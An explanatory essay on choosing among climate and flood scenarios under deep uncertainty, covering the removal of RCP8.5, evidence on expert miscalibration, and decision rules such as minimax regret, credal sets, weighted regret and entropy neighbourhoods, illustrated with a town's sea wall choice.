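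Nebojša Nakićenović, who had led the work on the 2000 report, and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grübler and Nakićenović, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Lempert, Nakićenović and colleagues (2004) developed the argument in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accepted probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity (the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause), because researchers can estimate those from temperature records. But emissions depend on economies and technologies, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

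They also expected published probabilities to do harm. People tend to treat a number as a fact about the world even when it only summarises opinion, and decision-makers find probabilities most credible when they suit their own values. Analysts who think their job is to reduce uncertainty may understate it or concentrate on the parts they can measure.

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people act on forecasts. A government that reads that high emissions are likely may cut them, which would make the forecast wrong. They consider this behaviour largely unpredictable, but think conditional probabilities could still be combined with scenarios, and they conclude that the question remains open.

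Schneider was right about what users would do, and his opponents had good reason to doubt expert estimates of emissions in 2100. But both sides were arguing about the weights of scenarios already on the list, and minimax regret doesn't use those weights. The IPCC's refusal to supply them therefore made no difference to a minimax regret analysis, but its decision to leave out the outlying disasters could have determined the result. Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach, which tests policies against many scenarios, requires subjective choices of models and input ranges. They advise reviewers to ask which plausible models, values and strategies an analysis has neglected that might make the recommended policy look vulnerable.

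### The rise and removal of RCP8.5

The next generation of scenarios included RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it assumes by 2100. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe it as a world with no new climate policy, heavy use of fossil fuels and emissions three times today's. A later version is called SSP5-8.5.

The highest scenario was useful to climate modellers because strong warming stands out clearly from natural variation. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) notes that many large ensembles, which are sets of repeated runs of one model, used only this scenario, even though current policies made it very unlikely. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the high scenarios assume an energy market at odds with the past decade's technological progress and relative prices.

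By 2021 the IPCC had judged RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 unlikely because of recent changes in how the world produces energy. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes the passage. The IPCC had previously given no likelihoods for scenarios, and it expressed this one in words. Other researchers tried to estimate likelihoods numerically. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the pathways with five sets of probabilistic emissions simulations and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely for the second half of the century.

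In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios for the next round of coordinated climate model runs, which will feed into the IPCC's seventh assessment. They dropped emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, judging that these have become implausible given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emission trends. They also revised the bottom of the range because many of the old low pathways no longer match actual emissions in the 2020s.

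The selection took almost three years. Participants presented proposals at a workshop in Reading in June 2023, and ScenarioMIP (2023) records that they also discussed criteria for choosing among them. The organisers then held two webinars, sent a draft to about 80 advisers around the world, and opened later drafts to public comment. The list stayed short partly because climate models take a lot of computing power to run.

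Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", set no numerical threshold, and openly call plausibility a subjective judgment. Yet they decline to give the seven scenarios probabilities, saying that this would take subjective judgments that the research community does not widely share. This is a little awkward, since their definition requires someone to judge whether a scenario's likelihood is negligible before including it. They can fairly answer that people who agree that a likelihood is negligible may agree on little else about it.

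The new top scenario, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back climate policy, cooperation breaks down, and renewables stop getting cheaper. The world burns considerably more fossil fuel than is in known reserves, though less than geologists think may exist. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those inside it, and they say that High is not "business as usual".

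| | Older set (SSP) | New set (CMIP7) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest warming, 2081–2100 | 1.2°C | 1.2°C |
| Highest warming, 2081–2100 | 6.1°C | 4.2°C |

*GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast substitute for full climate models, gives these figures relative to 1850–1900. The figures reflect two cutoffs. Within each scenario, the researchers keep only warming between the 5th and 95th percentiles, an explicit probability limit on how the climate responds. The panel's unquantified judgment about emissions limits which scenarios are included. A coastal planner who uses minimax regret and switches to the new set loses the top 1.9 degrees of the range, and may also lose the scenario that had determined the height of the wall.

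The change set off a public argument about whether the old scenario had been a mistake. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls it the normal updating that comes with each round of modelling and accuses those who present it otherwise of bad faith. In Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*, Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster estimate that progress on policy and technology has lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C, while a comparison with RCP8.5 would suggest 1.7°C. The average scenario without climate policy had about 3.5°C of warming, and RCP8.5 was always well above that, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from starting at an extreme scenario. Anyone who treated RCP8.5 as the expected result of doing nothing had assigned it a likelihood that its makers never gave, much as Schneider feared.

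The removal seems reasonable on the stated grounds, all of which outsiders can check. But it doesn't make severe warming implausible. The IAM Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers who produce such scenarios, says that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected.

Some omissions are harder to defend as judgments of plausibility. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* points out that the earlier scenarios contain no wars, civil or international. The new ones leave out the damage that climate change would do to economies and farms, so that researchers who study those impacts don't count them twice. The new scenarios also hold the effect of volcanoes at a steady average after 2033. A century without a war or a major eruption is very improbable. These simplifications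 suit climate modeling, but a minimax regret analysis that uses the scenarios will have the same omissions.

### How often reality falls outside expert ranges

Screening works only if the truth usually lies inside the range the experts keep. The largest body of evidence comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who asks experts about quantities whose true values they do not know but the analyst does, or soon will. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range one time in ten. Cooke then calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

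In 2018 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies with 320 experts, of whom 227, or 71 per cent, scored below 0.05. Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If four true values fall outside the ranges, two on each side, and the other six split evenly around the medians, the score is about 0.10, which still passes. With five outside, it drops to about 0.01. An expert can thus miss four times as often as intended and still pass, although one who errs consistently in one direction can fail with fewer misses. Cooke's remedy is to give more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions.

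People without special expertise can do badly too. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that should have missed the truth 2 per cent of the time, but 426 out of 1,000 answers missed.

Long-range energy forecasts in the 1970s failed differently, because most forecasters made the same mistake. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey compared American forecasts from that decade with the country's actual energy use in 2000. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range, lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible. Forecasters had expected energy use to keep growing with the economy as it had before the oil shocks. Consulting more forecasters would not have helped much, and a panel that dropped outliers would have discarded the few forecasts that were nearly right.

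Emissions scenarios have a better record so far. Jiesper Strandsbjerg Pedersen and colleagues compared four generations of IPCC scenarios with actual carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 and found the trend close to the medium scenarios in each. That counts in favour of the panels, although most of these scenarios run to 2100 and differ much less in their early decades than in their later ones. Emissions have already exceeded some old low pathways, so the lower end of the range can be wrong too.

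The evidence suggests that when experts say they are 90 per cent sure, a planner should expect them to be wrong more than one time in ten. These records don't yield a single miss rate that a planner could apply to the next panel, because Cooke's experts gave ranges with a stated probability and the emissions scenarios had none. Without one, nobody can say how often outcomes should fall outside the scenarios' range.

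### What a miss does to the guarantee

Minimax regret guarantees that the chosen option will fall short of the best one by no more than a known amount, but only in the scenarios on the list. If the town's panel drops the deluge, the low wall's largest regret is zero and it looks perfectly safe, even though its regret would be 80 if the deluge came.

The harm can be greater in Zachary's model of protection. Suppose again that λ and c are 1 and that the panel puts b, the damage the town would expect with no protection, between 1 and 10. The minimax regret choice is then a wall of 1.36 metres, and regret is at most 0.62 for any b in that range.

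| Actual b | Regret with the 1.36-metre wall | Multiple of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.48 | 4 |
| 100 | 21.3 | 34 |

If the panel's upper limit is too low by a factor of two, the regret is four times the calculated maximum. The analysis cannot reveal this error because it includes only the scenarios on the list. A narrower list also lowers the calculated maximum regret, so an overconfident panel makes the recommended option look safer than a careful panel would.

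An expected-cost calculation can fail just as badly if it gives the dangerous values of b no probability. But a planner who knows that similar panels' ranges have missed the true value one time in four can put a quarter of the probability outside the panel's range, and then has to decide how bad the outcomes there could be. Minimax regret does not use the miss rate, so its user can only widen the range and has to decide by how much.

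### The case for screening

Screening still has advantages over asking for a full probability distribution. It requires few resources, at least compared with the analysis that follows it. A town can convene eleven people for a few days, and even the climate panel relied largely on workshops and written comments, while the model runs need supercomputers.

A list of scenarios with reasons attached also gives critics something specific to challenge. Critics of RCP8.5 pointed to coal use, energy prices and the cost of solar power, and the panel eventually removed the scenario on similar grounds. An expert who puts the chance of a deluge at 7 per cent may have equally good reasons, but a critic who puts it at 4 per cent will often find it hard to say which of them is wrong.

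Screening may also demand less of the experts, because they don't have to defend precise probabilities. One specialist may put the chance of a flood at 5 per cent and another at 40 per cent, but both can vote to keep it if they agree that anything above 1 per cent deserves attention. This helps most with scenarios far from the cutoff. If one specialist puts the chance of a flood at half a per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent, they will disagree about whether to keep it because they disagree about its probability.

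It isn't known whether experts are more accurate when they only have to say "in" or "out" than when they give numbers. Cooke's studies score numerical answers, and a list of plausible scenarios is much harder to score. A panel that calls a flood plausible isn't wrong if the flood never comes. Its only visible errors are the floods it left out that then happened, so a panel that cares about its reputation has a reason to keep nearly everything. If it does, the most extreme flood again determines the height of the town's wall.

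## Credal sets: limiting the probability distributions

When a panel keeps the deluge on its list, minimax regret counts it in full, however unlikely the panel thinks it is. A credal set lets the town keep the deluge but limit its probability. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) defines a credal set as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. If the town considers only the dry future and the deluge, a distribution is a single number p, the chance of a deluge, and a credal set is a range of values of p, from a lowest, δ, to a highest, ε.

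Expert screening allows only the two extreme ranges for the probability of the deluge. A town that drops the deluge sets its probability to zero, and a town that keeps it without further comment allows any probability from 0 to 1. Limits can also compare the probabilities of different states. In one example from Nakharutai and colleagues, the only restrictions are that one state is no more likely than another and has a chance of at most 30 per cent.

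### Ellsberg's "reasonable" distributions

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed such a restriction in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), a paper best known for a puzzle about betting. In the puzzle, a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that the chance of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third.

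Ellsberg pointed out that people usually prescribe minimax regret and similar rules for complete ignorance, whereas someone facing the urn knows that the chance of red is one third and that the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. He called a distribution "reasonable" if it is one that a person's information "does not permit him confidently to rule out".

His decision rule combines a best estimate with the worst reasonable case. If ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1, each option scores

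ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff under any reasonable distribution).

Suppose the town's best estimate of the probability of the deluge is 20 per cent, and its reasonable range is 10 to 50 per cent. The low wall has an expected cost of 54 on the best estimate and 90 in the worst reasonable case, while the high wall costs 70 in both. The town builds the low wall if its confidence in the best estimate is above about 0.56.

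Ellsberg imagined a critic objecting that this counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already gives them their proper weight. He answered that a person may know how little evidence supports the estimate, and can then sensibly prefer an option whose expected result hardly varies across the reasonable range, provided it does nearly as well on the best estimate. That is a good defence of caution, but the rule still depends on where the range ends. If the town thought no probability above 30 per cent was reasonable, the low wall would cost at most 66 on average and would be the better choice under the rule at any level of confidence.

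### A threshold for reliability

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) made the cutoff explicit in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. They describe Miss Julie, who considers bets on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects a very even contest. She has never heard of the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which. If forced to name a single number, she would give each player a probability of one half in all three matches. Yet she may gladly bet on the first match and refuse the same bet on the others.

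Gärdenfors and Sahlin explain this by giving each distribution a degree of reliability, based on how well her information supports it. She discards every distribution below a threshold, then picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the remaining distributions. Suppose a bet costs 40 and pays 100 if the chosen player wins. If the reliable probabilities for the first match run from 48 to 52 per cent, her worst expected result is a gain of 8, so she accepts. If they run from 10 to 90 per cent for the second match, her worst expected result is a loss of 30, so she refuses to bet on either player.

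In the third match, only probabilities near zero and near one pass the threshold, because she knows the match won't be even. The gap in the middle doesn't affect the worst case, which depends only on the extremes. It doesn't affect the regret rules below either, so theorists can usually fill such gaps and assume that the set is convex.

Unlike probabilities, degrees of reliability don't have to add up to one. A lower threshold admits more distributions and makes Miss Julie more cautious, so she could set it according to how much is at stake.

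### Maxmin expected utility

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) derived the same worst-case rule from conditions on a person's choices, and it then became standard in economics. Under maxmin expected utility, a person calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in a set C and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

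Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's choices follow this rule, for some utility function and some closed and convex C, exactly when the choices satisfy five conditions. Three are fairly standard: the person can rank all the options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two give the rule its distinctive form.

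Certainty independence means that if a person prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it when both options have the same probability of being replaced by the same sure result. Uncertainty aversion means that if she ranks two options equally, she must consider tossing a coin to choose between them at least as good as either. For example, if an urn contains an unknown mix of red and black balls, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives her a chance of winning of exactly one half.

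As long as the person isn't indifferent between all options, only one set C fits her choices. But C reflects her caution as well as her beliefs. Suppose the town follows Ellsberg's rule with a confidence of one half, a best estimate of 20 per cent and a reasonable range of 10 to 50 per cent. It would make the same choices as a maxmin planner with a range of 15 to 35 per cent. An observer who saw only the choices would infer the narrower range, although the town regards the wider one as reasonable. The town therefore can't use the theorem to work out which distributions are plausible.

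In the sea wall example, maxmin picks the high wall whenever 30 + 120ε exceeds 70, which means ε is above one third. The bottom of the range does not affect the choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that their result applies to Wald's rule for losses but not to Savage's rule for regret, which needs separate treatment.

### Two ways to take regret over a range

There are two ways to extend minimax regret to a credal set, and they can give different answers.

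*Scenario-by-scenario regret* compares the town with someone who knows which future will come. The analyst starts with the regrets R(x, s) from the first section, averages them using a distribution p, and looks for the p in the set that makes the average largest:

largest over p in the set of Σ p(s) × R(x, s).

The low wall has a regret of 80 in the deluge and none in the dry future, so its average is 80p, which is at most 80ε. The high wall has a regret of 40 in the dry future only, so its average is 40(1 − p), which is at most 40(1 − δ). The rule picks the high wall when 80ε is greater than 40(1 − δ), or

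2ε + δ > 1.

*Distribution-by-distribution regret* compares the town with someone who knows the right probability of a deluge but not whether one will come. For each p, the analyst finds the option with the lowest expected cost and measures how far x falls short of it:

largest over p in the set of [expected C(x) under p − smallest expected C(z) under p over all options z].

The low wall's expected cost exceeds the high wall's by 120p − 40. Its largest regret is therefore 120ε − 40 if ε is above one third, and the high wall's is 40 − 120δ if δ is below one third. The rule picks the high wall when 120ε − 40 is greater than 40 − 120δ, or

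(δ + ε)/2 > 1/3.

One third is also the break-even probability for a planner who minimises expected cost. This is because, with two options and two states, the difference between the expected costs is a straight line in p, which we can write as m(p − p\*), where p\* is the break-even probability and m is the slope. The largest regrets are m(ε − p\*) for one option and m(p\* − δ) for the other. The slope cancels when we compare them, so the choice depends only on whether the midpoint of the range is above p\*. The midpoint also gives the right answer when the whole range lies on one side of p\*, in which case one option has no regret.

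A planner who uses distribution-by-distribution regret therefore makes the same choice as one who minimises expected cost using the midpoint of the probability range. Under total ignorance the range runs from 0 to 1, so the planner acts as if the deluge had a probability of one half.

The midpoint rule can fail when there is a third option. Suppose the town could also build a medium wall, which costs 45 in the dry future and 100 in a deluge. Under total ignorance, the largest regrets are 80 for the low wall, 30 for the medium wall and 40 for the high wall, so the town builds the medium wall. But at even odds, the medium wall has an expected cost of 72.5 and the high wall costs 70, so a planner who minimised expected cost would build the high wall.

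### Where the rules disagree

Both forms of regret reduce to ordinary minimax regret when the set contains every distribution, and both agree with expected cost when it contains only one. For sets between these extremes, the two forms can differ, as the table shows for the two original walls.

| Range for the deluge | Maxmin expected utility | Scenario-by-scenario regret | Distribution-by-distribution regret |
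|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Low | Low | Low |
| 5–40% | High | Low | Low |
| 10–50% | High | High | Low |
| 30–50% | High | High | High |
| 0–100% | High | High | High |

The range of 5 to 40 per cent comes from the two specialists in the last section, who disagreed about a flood's probability but could both vote to keep it on the list. If that flood is the deluge, keeping it on the list leads the town to build the high wall, whereas using the two estimates as a range leads it to build the low wall under both regret rules.

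When the probability of the deluge can be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, the two regret rules favour different walls. Scenario-by-scenario regret includes the loss that even a planner who knew the right probability would expect from not knowing the future. This loss is 8 when the deluge has a 10 per cent chance and 20 when it has a 50 per cent chance. The high wall has its greatest regret at 10 per cent, 28 without the loss and 36 with it. The low wall has its greatest regret at 50 per cent, 20 without the loss and 40 with it. Including the loss therefore changes the choice from the low wall to the high wall.

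Distribution-by-distribution regret seems the better measure of what the town could have avoided, since the town could not have learned the future by choosing a different wall. Savage also used this form for groups, with each member's opinion as a distribution. Most of the theory uses scenario-by-scenario regret, though, and it is easy to switch between the two without noticing. Halpern (2018), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, first describes regret in words as a comparison with the best option under each distribution, then gives the scenario-by-scenario formula.

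Neither form of regret reproduces the choices that led Ellsberg to his reasonable distributions. When the choice is between a bet on red and a bet on black, scenario-by-scenario regret is at most two thirds of the prize for red and one third for black, so the rule picks black, the colour with the unknown odds. Distribution-by-distribution regret gives a tie, because the midpoint of black's range of probabilities is one third, the same as red's probability. If someone adopts a credal set because they dislike unknown odds, minimizing maximum regret may therefore not lead to choices that reflect that dislike.

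### What Stoye's axioms assume about beliefs

Jörg Stoye gave axioms for minimax regret, roughly as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for maxmin. In Stoye (2011), *Statistical decisions under ambiguity*, the decision maker faces several possible models of the world and has no probabilities for them. Ordinary minimax regret then requires an axiom called symmetry. Roughly, the decision maker's ranking of the options must stay the same if we swap what every option yields in one event with what it yields in another. This means no event may count as more likely than another, even if it contains more scenarios.

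No probability distribution can express this symmetry. If a deluge, a storm and a dry year are equally likely, "deluge or storm" must be twice as likely as a dry year, but the symmetry requires treating the two events alike.

The axioms for regret over a credal set do not require symmetry, so they allow a person to regard some events as more likely than others. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, identifies the ambiguity a person perceives with cases where a new option changes how they rank the old ones, as the lease to the port did in the first section. Someone with a single distribution never reverses a ranking this way.

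Both approaches take the list of states as given, so a town that removes the deluge from the list and treats the remaining states alike still satisfies symmetry.

### Weights instead of a boundary

The boundary of a credal set is often hard to justify. In Halpern's example, a person believes that a coin's chance of heads is between one third and two thirds. It would be strange for her to take two thirds seriously but dismiss a slightly higher number. She may also think that values near one half are more likely than values near the boundary, but the set cannot represent this.

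Evidence can also fail to narrow the set. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, consider a coin whose chance of heads is between 25 and 75 per cent. The usual method updates each distribution separately. The tosses are independent under each distribution, so after 100 tosses the range for the next toss is still 25 to 75 per cent, whatever the results were.

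*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) deals with both problems by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. For each option, the rule multiplies the expected scenario-by-scenario regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight. It then selects the option whose largest product is smallest. A credal set is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. If each distribution assigns probability 1 to a single scenario, the rule matches the one based on degrees of membership, described in the first section.

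Suppose the town gives full weight to a 10 per cent chance of a deluge and weight w to a 50 per cent chance. The high wall's largest weighted regret is 36, and the low wall's is 40w or 8, whichever is greater. The town builds the high wall only if w is above 0.9, so a small doubt about the 50 per cent figure can switch its choice to the low wall.

When evidence E arrives, the weights change according to how well each distribution predicted it:

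new weight = (old weight × probability of E under the distribution) / (the largest such product in the set).

Halpern and Leung illustrate this with a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, depending on the height of the stairs, and the customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can carry on, go back for a new batch, or open the box and check. The regrets of these three options are as follows.

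| | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot checks. Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret from carrying on is now about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot carries on. If it had updated each distribution separately, it would still have checked, because each distribution would still give probability 1 to its own number of broken cupcakes.

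In their 2015 paper, Halpern and Leung say that the weights work much like a second-order probability, meaning a probability placed over distributions. The weights enter the decision differently, though, because Halpern and Leung never average the distributions into one. Someone still has to supply the initial weights, and Halpern accepts that in general they are subjective. Giving every distribution an initial weight of 1 avoids favouring any of them, but the initial answer is then as sensitive to extreme distributions as it would be with an unweighted set.

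### Cutoffs drawn from data

With enough data, the analyst can exclude the distributions that fit them badly. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it assigns to the data divided by the highest probability that any model in the class assigns to them. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) count a model as plausible at level α if its relative likelihood is at least α. At α = 1, only the best-fitting models remain, and as α approaches zero, the set grows to include almost every model in the class.

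Suppose that ten towns similar to ours have kept records for as long as a wall lasts, and that two of them had a deluge. If their floods are independent, the best-fitting probability is 0.2, and the relative likelihood of any other p is

(p/0.2)² × ((1 − p)/0.8)⁸.

A 50 per cent chance of a deluge, for example, has a relative likelihood of about 0.15. The choice of wall now depends on α.

| Cutoff α | Range for the deluge | Scenario-by-scenario regret | Distribution-by-distribution regret |
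|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8–37% | Low | Low |
| 0.15 | 4–50% | High | Low |
| 0.01 | 1–67% | High | High |

The meaning of α doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the deluge. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, cite a classical theorem showing that the plausible set is a confidence region in large samples. With one unknown probability, an α of 0.15 corresponds to about 95 per cent confidence, meaning that the set would contain the true probability in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. This is an advantage over a panel's vote. But someone still has to choose the confidence level, and in the table that choice can decide which wall the town builds. Halpern and Leung make a similar complaint about a likelihood threshold proposed by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, calling it somewhat arbitrary.

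Their own weights need no threshold. If the town starts with a weight of 1 on every p from 0 to 1, the weights after the ten records are the relative likelihoods. The largest weighted regret is then about 19 for the low wall and 32 for the high wall, so the town builds the low wall. High probabilities of a deluge stay in the calculation, but they fit the records too poorly to determine the answer.

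Likelihood cutoffs are especially useful for dangers that have not yet happened. Löhr and colleagues simulate a driver who can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a longer, safe detour. About 27 per cent of drives on the short route end in a crash. One simulated driver estimates the chance of a crash from past data. As long as the data contain no crash, it estimates the risk as zero and takes the short route, even though its objective is to avoid bad outcomes. Another keeps every crash probability that passes the likelihood cutoff, and it never crashes.

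If none of k records contains a deluge, the cutoff admits any probability up to 1 − α^(1/k). With α at 0.15, this upper limit is 17 per cent after ten records and about 2 per cent after a hundred. With no records it is 100 per cent, and the town again uses ordinary minimax regret, so data can't exclude a kind of flood that nobody has had the chance to observe.

The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Halpern and Leung warn that their updating is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable, which it is not on a coast where the sea is rising. An analyst could model the rise and estimate its effect, but would have to decide which models to consider, and the likelihoods can compare only those models.

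When the data are counts of outcomes, as in the flood records, the plausible set is also an entropy neighbourhood. Löhr and colleagues show that it contains exactly the distributions whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is at most ln(1/α) divided by the amount of evidence. This maximum, the neighbourhood's radius, is about 0.19 for the town's ten records with α at 0.15, and would be about 0.0019 for a thousand records.

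## Entropy neighbourhoods: limiting the distance from a reference model

A town with few flood records may still have a flood model that it partly trusts. It can use this model as its reference and define an entropy neighbourhood around it.

### Relative entropy and the radius

If the reference model gives scenario s a probability q(s) and an alternative gives it p(s), the relative entropy of the alternative from the reference model is

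D = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s)).

D is zero if the two agree, and it rises as the alternative puts more probability on events that the reference model treats as rare. If the alternative is true, D is also the average evidence each new observation adds in its favour, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, give a reason to prefer relative entropy to similar measures. It is the only one in a broad family that leads to the same worst case whether the analyst uses the data all at once or in two batches.

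With only a deluge and a dry future, the formula becomes

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the town's model gives the deluge a 5 per cent chance. An alternative that gives it a one-third chance has a relative entropy of about 0.40. A neighbourhood with that radius is a credal set in which the chance of a deluge runs from zero to one third, so the rules in the last section apply to it. Once the radius passes about 0.05, the lower end is zero and only the upper end matters.

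| Highest probability of a deluge in the set | Radius if the model says 5% | Radius if the model says 1% | Rule that switches to the high wall beyond this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.40 | 0.91 | Worst-case expected cost |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.61 | Scenario-by-scenario regret |
| 66.7% | 1.38 | 2.44 | Distribution-by-distribution regret |
| 100% | 3.00 | 4.61 | None; the set now contains every distribution |

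The radius means little without the reference model. A planner who minimises worst-case expected cost with a radius of 0.5 builds the high wall if the reference probability is 5 per cent and the low wall if it is 1 per cent.

### The worst case is a tilted version of the model

The best-known users of these neighbourhoods are the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. They took the idea from robust control, a branch of engineering that tries to keep a system stable when the model of it is wrong. Their *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* sets the problem up as a game in which the decision maker picks an option and an imaginary opponent picks the distribution that makes it look worst.

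In one version of the game the opponent may choose any distribution but pays a penalty θ for each unit of relative entropy. In terms of costs, he maximises

Σ p(s) × C(x, s) − θD.

When he has done as well as he can, he gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one scenario to another. The quantity C(x, s) − θ ln(p(s)/q(s)) must therefore be the same in every scenario, which gives

p(s) = q(s) × exp(C(x, s)/θ) / (the sum of the same product over all scenarios).

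Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The opponent multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The low wall costs 120 more in a deluge than in a dry future, so he multiplies the odds of a deluge by exp(120/θ). If θ is 53.3, that factor is 9.5, and the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:2. The high wall costs 70 in both futures, so tilting leaves the probabilities unchanged.

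In the other version there is no penalty, but the opponent must stay within the radius. Watson and Holmes show that the worst distribution has the same tilted form and always lies on the boundary, because he can make any distribution inside the boundary worse by moving it towards the costliest outcome. *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) gives the formula that connects the two versions. The worst expected cost within radius r is the smallest value, over all θ, of

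θ ln(Σ q(s) × exp(C(x, s)/θ)) + θr.

The analyst can therefore search over one number instead of every distribution. In the penalty version, an option's score is the first term alone. A high θ brings the decision maker close to minimising expected cost under the reference model, and a low θ expresses more distrust of that model.

The two versions can lead to different choices, because the θ that matches a given radius varies from option to option. With a fixed penalty, the town builds the high wall once θ is below about 29.5. At that threshold, the opponent gives the deluge a 76 per cent chance, so the low wall's expected cost is about 121. Subtracting the penalty of about 51 leaves 70, the cost of the high wall. With a fixed radius, the town switches to the high wall as soon as the worst-case probability reaches 33 per cent. Anyone judging whether the worst case is believable needs to know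 which version produced it.

Williams points out in lecture slides on robust rules that caution raises the average cost if the model is right. If the chance of a deluge is 5 per cent, the low wall costs 36 on average, so a town that builds the high wall pays 34 more for protection against errors in its model.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Hansen and Sargent divide uncertainty into three kinds. Risk means not knowing the outcome when the probabilities are known. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities are wrong in a way nobody has identified.

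The 5 per cent figure might be an average of two flood models, one giving a 2 per cent chance of a deluge with a weight of 80 per cent, and the other a 17 per cent chance with a weight of 20 per cent. If the town doubts only the weights, the most pessimistic weighting puts all the weight on the second model. The chance is then 17 per cent, well short of one third, so the low wall is still cheaper and ambiguity alone can never change the decision here.

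Misspecification can, and very little is needed once the town also allows for ambiguity. A one-third chance has a relative entropy of only 0.08 from the 17 per cent model, compared with 0.40 from the average. A town that considered only how wrong the average could be would feel much safer than it should.

For this reason Hansen and Sargent attach separate penalties to the two kinds of doubt. Using the same penalty for both simplifies the calculation, because the analyst can work with a single combined distribution, but they find this too restrictive for many problems.

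### Regret inside a neighbourhood

Hansen and Sargent's usual criterion is worst-case expected utility, not regret. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago review, Barlevy (2010) notes that economists who study treatment choice had used minimax regret but macroeconomists had not.

The choice of criterion makes a large difference in the sea wall example. Below a radius of 0.40, both criteria favour the low wall because it has the lower expected cost under every distribution in the neighbourhood. Between 0.40 and 1.38, worst-case expected cost favours the high wall, while distribution-by-distribution regret still favours the low one. A planner who uses that form of regret can thus distrust the reference model much more before switching to the high wall.

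Watson and Holmes compare options in pairs within an entropy neighbourhood. They tilt the reference model by the difference between the two options' costs, so a deluge is likely in the worst case for the low wall, and a dry future is nearly certain in the worst case for the high wall. Most other work on regret uses Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the amount of probability moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves, with the moves chosen to make the total as small as possible.

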